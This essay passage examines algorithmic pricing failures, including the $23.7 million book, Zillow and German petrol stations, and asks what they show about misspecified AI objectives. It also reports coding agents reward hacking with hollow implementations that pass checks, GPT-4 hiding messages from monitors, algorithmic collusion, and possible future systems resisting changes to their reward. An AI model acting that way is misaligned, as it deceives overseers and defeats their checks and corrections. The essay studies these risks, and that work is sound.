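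Amazon also checks prices itself. It warns sellers about possible pricing errors, deactivates listings in more serious cases and shows a reference price, according to an Amazon notice. An Amazon moderator in the forum thread *Amazon potential high price error* said the company compares each price with others available to customers. These checks can flag prices wrongly. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, a user asked why Amazon had deactivated a book listed at $10.95 when about six other sellers were charging $11 to $12 for the same title. Comparing sellers' prices also can't reveal an error they all share, such as every price being 5% too high.

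The checks can also miss an absurd price. In the thread *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, a seller on Amazon's British site describes listing a £599 product at £10 for one minute to see how the fees would change. Buyers ordered 30 units, and the seller estimated the loss at more than £17,700, based on the full selling price. An account manager promised to cancel the orders, but Amazon kept shipping them, and 18 had shipped by the time the seller posted.

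The seller blamed bots. Other sellers doubted this, pointing out that bargain hunters watch the site all day and that people who had saved the item might have received an alert. They also doubted that the price was live for only a minute, since Amazon can take from 15 minutes to over an hour to update. One said Amazon had always immediately suppressed prices they mistyped. The account is unverified, and a person set the price, not a program, but it suggests that a seller may have little time to catch an error. Even if this seller noticed within a minute, only a check before the price went live would have prevented the sales.

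A pause between order and dispatch gives people more time to stop a pricing failure. EcommerceBytes relayed advice that sellers who ship their own orders can check prices before dispatch. The pause doesn't help sellers notice an error sooner, but it keeps the harm reversible for longer. It protects only sellers, because delaying dispatch doesn't help a buyer who has paid too much.

Limiting how fast prices can change also gives people more time to notice a failure. If separate software had stopped a £12.99 game from falling by more than 5% a day, its seller would have lost 65p a copy on the first day, and the price would have taken 140 days to reach 1p. With the same limit on bordeebook's increases, the book's price would have taken 48 days to rise tenfold, rather than ten days. But the limit slows good changes too. Profnath could not have cut its price from millions of dollars to $106.23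 overnight unless a person could bypass the limit, and that bypass would also let through a mistake typed in by hand, such as a price of £10. The limit doesn't stop slow drift either. A price that rises by 0.1% a day will be 5% too high after 49 days, without a noticeable jump.

Germany's petrol rule of April 2026 limits how often stations can raise prices but not by how much, and stations compensated with one large increase. The motoring club ADAC compared more than 14,000 stations and found that petrol rose by just over nine cents a litre at noon and then fell slowly, according to heise online's *ADAC* (2026). ADAC attributes this to a risk surcharge that companies add when they can raise prices only once. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* found higher margins on petrol but no significant effect on diesel. In the first six weeks, 2,995 of 15,240 stations appeared to have raised prices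 outside the permitted time, despite possible fines of up to €100,000, according to Newswav's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule*.

Staged release means trying new software on a small share of products or shops before using it everywhere. It limits the harm from bugs that show up at once. If a software update caused RepricerExpress's fault, for example, trying the update first on 1% of customers would have exposed far fewer sellers to penny sales. A trial is less useful when it ends before the harm appears. Zillow learned what a home was worth only when it sold the home months later. At German petrol stations, margins began to rise about a year after neighbouring stations had adopted pricing software, so a trial of a few weeks would have shown no increase.

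## What pricing failures can and cannot show about AI objectives

The $23.7 million book has become a stock example in writing about AI safety. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites it as proof that "runaway dynamics are possible even in the simplest cases". In a talk on his field, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer calls it "a tragedy of algorithmic interaction". The argument behind such examples has four premises:

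1. The pricing systems pursued the objective that their operators had stated.
2. The harm came from a gap between that objective and what people wanted.
3. The operators were competent and had money at stake.
4. More capable AI systems will face the same gap.

If all four claims are true, people should expect misspecified objectives in the AI systems they deploy. Each of the first three is true of some pricing failures, but it is hard to find a single failure for which all three are clearly true.

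### Rules that optimise nothing

Bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times a rival's. It did not compare outcomes or search for a better price, so its rule was an objective only in a loose sense. This limitation matters little if the claim is only that people leave things out of their instructions.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make that claim in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every situation, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas does not cover rotten peas or a hurricane. The reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to software objectives, and pricing has examples of most of them. Bordeebook probably did not foresee a rival that would follow its price upwards. The seller who complained that minimum prices would take weeks to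 enter was avoiding the work of drafting. Zalando had no model of individual customers, so it could not include their loyalty in its formula. At Tmall, the researchers revised the reward as they learned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They also explain why people handle incomplete instructions better than machines do. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its way, but a worker paid only to carry them will walk around it, because law, custom and the fear of looking foolish add unwritten terms to the contract. Likewise, a shop assistant told to charge 27% more than the shop next door would not price an item at $2 million.

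The book is a good example of a missing unwritten term. But a missing maximum price is close to a plain drafting mistake, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not consider such mistakes the interesting or challenging cases.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A stronger claim is that optimisation itself widens the gap between a target and a goal. This claim is usually based on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

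*Regressional* failures come from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, the option with the highest measure will tend to have a large error. Zalando's software picks the discount with the best forecast. Suppose that eight discounts would each really earn €10 a pair, and that the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of €2. The highest of the eight forecasts will average about €12.85, which is €2.85 more than the discount would earn. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is often mild. In this example, the chosen discount is as good as any other, and Zalando's actual system did raise profits.

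In an *extremal* failure, the measure reaches values at which it is no longer linked to the goal. Bordeebook's 27% markup made sense only at prices that a customer might pay. The book's pricing fits this type, except that a feedback loop, rather than an optimiser, pushed the price to the extreme.

*Causal* failures occur when someone raises the measure without doing what made it track the goal. If the shareholders' account is right, Zillow's purchase target failed this way, because the company met it by raising its offers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a lesson from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that it can be better to reward a measurable task less when another important task is hard to measure. At Zillow, managers could see purchases every day but losses only months later.

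An adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. The drivers at Reagan National Airport who switched off their apps to raise fares did much the same, since the system paid them more when they seemed scarce.

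These types help identify what went wrong, but they are easy to fit to a case afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that wider use of Goodhart's law may have made its meaning ambiguous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that none of the main papers on the law, theirs included, tries to identify which models would be informative about its most extreme forms. The drivers' trick is a clear case of the adversarial type, but it provides little evidence about how a far more capable system would treat its own measure.

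### One clear case in fourteen

The premise about a gap in the objective is the easiest to check. The test is whether a bug, a false belief, a bad objective or a conflict of interest best explains the harm in each case. The table sorts fourteen cases in which software set or guided real prices, counting the poster cartels as one case.

| Likeliest explanation | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Penny sales of 2014; Informed's fault of 2018 | 2 |
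| False data | Postage charges on Amazon's British site | 1 |
| Objective misspecified for the operator | The $23.7 million book | 1 |
| Objective or something else | Zillow; the airline with 25-year-old code; Uber in Sydney; the airport drivers; Instacart's price tests; Anthropic's office shop | 6 |
| Conflict of interest with buyers | Poster cartels; RealPage; Project Nessie; German petrol stations | 4 |

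The six doubtful cases may not involve a misspecified objective, for several reasons. Zillow may have made bad forecasts, and the airline's forecasts, fare list and code were all faulty. Uber and Instacart withdrew their prices only after a public outcry, so both may have been content with the objective until then. At the airport, the count of available drivers was arguably false. Claude was told to make a profit in the office shop but did not pursue that goal well.

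The premise therefore clearly holds in one case, and in seven if it also holds in every doubtful case. If the premise also covers what buyers wanted, the four conflicts of interest bring the total to eleven. But those four suggest that firms can state quite well what they want and that pursuing it harms other people, whereas the argument about AI usually concerns people who fail to state what they want.

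### Careless sellers and careful firms

Both booksellers were established businesses. Eisen noted that one had received more than 8,000 customer ratings in the previous year and the other more than 125,000. Businesses of that size can hardly give much thought to one old textbook. A seller with 100,000 listings who spent a minute choosing a maximum price for each would need about 1,667 hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost about $25,000, far more than the seller could hope to earn from the book. A general ceiling, such as ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, would have cost much less, so the sellers were still careless to omit one, though about something that barely mattered to them.

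Zillow, Uber and Anthropic had specialists and good reasons to get prices right, so their failures would be much better evidence that competent people misspecify objectives, but all three cases are doubtful. Uber's pricing during the Sydney siege comes closest to meeting all of the first three premises. However, Uber had already agreed to cap emergency fares in the United States, so it knew what its formula left out. It had not yet fixed a known gap, which is a more ordinary failing than being unable to see one.

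### Whether more capable systems would do better

A modern language model would presumably recognise $23.7 million as an absurd price for a textbook, because training on human writing gives it much of the common sense that a repricer lacks. More capable systems may therefore fill in many of the terms missing from a written objective, but they can still fail to act on them. Claude, for example, agreed that discounts for nearly every customer made no sense, then went back to offering them within days.

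A more capable system may also pursue a flawed target more effectively. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failures are hard to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it grows more powerful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the language models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their own measure of success, but suggests that later models might. Recent coding agents already meet their targets without doing the intended work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) counts 2,243 runs in one category of "hollow" implementations, which passed the automatic check without serving its purpose. This supports the premise better than anything in the pricing record, because it comes from capable systems that were trying to meet a target.

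*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that pushing a measure too far may be useless or actively harmful, depending on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Guardrails help by ruling out some of the largest gaps. In the two-seller market, a price floor did this for the seller whose software maximised units sold. Even a more capable optimiser could do no more damage there than the floor allowed, unless it could get around the floor.

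### Failures that need more than one system

Some failures could still occur even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of interacting systems into three kinds: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where systems with different goals reach an outcome that all of them could have improved on; and collusion, where systems cooperate in a way that harms someone else.

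Their driving experiment shows how miscoordination arises. They trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed its own rule correctly, much as each bookseller's program did.

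Hammond and colleagues mention the book in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, but it fits their definition of conflict better, because both sellers would have done better at a normal price. They also say that the German petrol study "strongly" suggests that algorithms learned to collude, although fast price-matching rules could explain much of the evidence.

They expect the three kinds of failure to develop differently as AI systems become more capable. Miscoordination should become less common as systems get better at communicating and predicting one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse because better systems are also better at serving their own side. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it at all. The pricing experiments give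 more mixed evidence, since better software would end the high prices that came from failed exploration.

Interaction can also do serious damage in markets full of competent firms. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-speed trading programs made this "flash crash" worse by exploiting brief imbalances, though they did not start it. Despite the size of the loss, the crash is poor evidence of misspecified objectives, because the programs were apparently doing what their owners wanted, which was to trade profitably.

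Writers on AI also cite feedback loops that the known incidents do not demonstrate. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of house-price predictions that influence real prices, which then influence later predictions. Such a loop is plausible, and Zillow may have pushed up some local prices, but nobody has shown that this distorted its own forecasts.

### Which failures reach the record

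The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, includes the book and Zillow cases. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors review it. They file all reports on the same event under one number, according to the founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). By 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Only 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions, and most of them sent in articles they happened to read.

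Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Differences at each stage compound. If a shocking failure, such as a game on sale for a penny, has a 90% chance of passing each filter, about 53% of such failures reach the database. If a dull one, such as a rent that is 3% too high, has a 50% chance each time, fewer than 2% do.

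Failures like the $14.00 price floor are also likely to go unrecorded. Repricer.com probably wrote a guide to that mistake because its customers make it, but no newspaper would report it. The table's small number of clear objective failures may therefore understate how common such failures are.

The database entries need careful reading. The title of the book entry attributes the incident to "Amazon Algorithmic Pricing", although two independent sellers had chosen the rules. The title of the Zillow entry attributes the failure to the accuracy of the pricing tool, which is the company's explanation and omits the alleged purchase target. The CNN article filed there, *Zillow to exit its home buying business, cut 25% of staff* (2021), reports an average loss of $80,771 per home sold in the third quarter. That figure probably includes the $304 million write-down, most of which concerned homes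 Zillow had not yet sold. Divided among the 3,032 homes it did sell, the write-down alone is about $100,000 per home.

News reports rarely contain the technical details needed to identify a cause. Explaining the penny sales, for example, requires knowing whether sellers had set a price floor. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that developers or operators had responded publicly to only 5.8% of new incidents in the AI Incident Database since it began requesting responses. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable.

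Lawsuits supply more detail, but each side selects the details that help its case. Zillow's shareholders had to show that the company misled them, which gave them an incentive to stress deliberate decisions by managers, while Zillow had an incentive to stress an unpredictable market. Cases like this usually settle before a court decides who is right.

We don't know what share of pricing systems fail, because nobody counts the ones that work. Chen, Mislove and Wilson saw no runaway prices on the 513 best-selling products where they detected algorithmic sellers. But if 0.6% of such products had runaway prices, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. Among ten million similar products, that rate would mean 60,000 runaway prices. Their data are compatible with either a very rare problem or a fairly common one, and one famous case of a book with a runaway price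 is not enough to tell which.

### The case for ordinary incentives

A sceptic can accept all these facts and deny that they have much to do with AI. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* attributes the harm from digital platforms to economic rents, which are profits above the competitive level that come from controlling something scarce. A platform that controls access to customers can show them worse information and still keep them. On this view, we can explain the poster cartels, RealPage and Project Nessie without a theory of misspecified objectives. Firms want high prices and software is a new way to get them, so the remedy is competition law rather than better-written objectives.

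Economists can also use the theory of incomplete contracts to argue against the alarming conclusion. People leave out a clause when writing it would cost more than it is likely to save, so some misspecification is a sensible choice. This argument fits the booksellers, whose mistake cost them almost nothing, but it fits Zillow poorly, because Zillow lost an entire business.

Operators also learn from losses. Profnath cut its price, Anthropic made Claude check costs before quoting, and Amazon introduced default price limits. Operators have less reason to learn when buyers bear the loss, but the law can give them a reason. Schwartz (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, argues that antitrust law cannot protect consumers from "gullible" pricing algorithms without also threatening useful business conduct, and proposes that firms using them owe a duty of care. Such a duty could make a harmful pricing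 rule expensive for the firm that uses it, without anyone having to prove a conspiracy.

The incentive account is strongest for the four conflicts of interest and weakest for the book, from which neither seller gained. It is also incomplete for Zillow, because rivalry with Opendoor explains why the company wanted more homes but not why it paid so much that its losses far exceeded its own limits.

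Manheim accepts that the failures so far have been "minimally disruptive" and that the simple systems involved were unlikely to cause catastrophes. He still expects the problems to grow as systems become more complex and more numerous, and doubts that people can safely leave them until later. People can learn from losses only if they survive the first one and can still change the system afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss future systems that might resist changes to their reward function, and call their own suggestions for that case speculative. No repricer has resisted its owner setting a maximum price, so experience with repricers is no guide to that kind of resistance.
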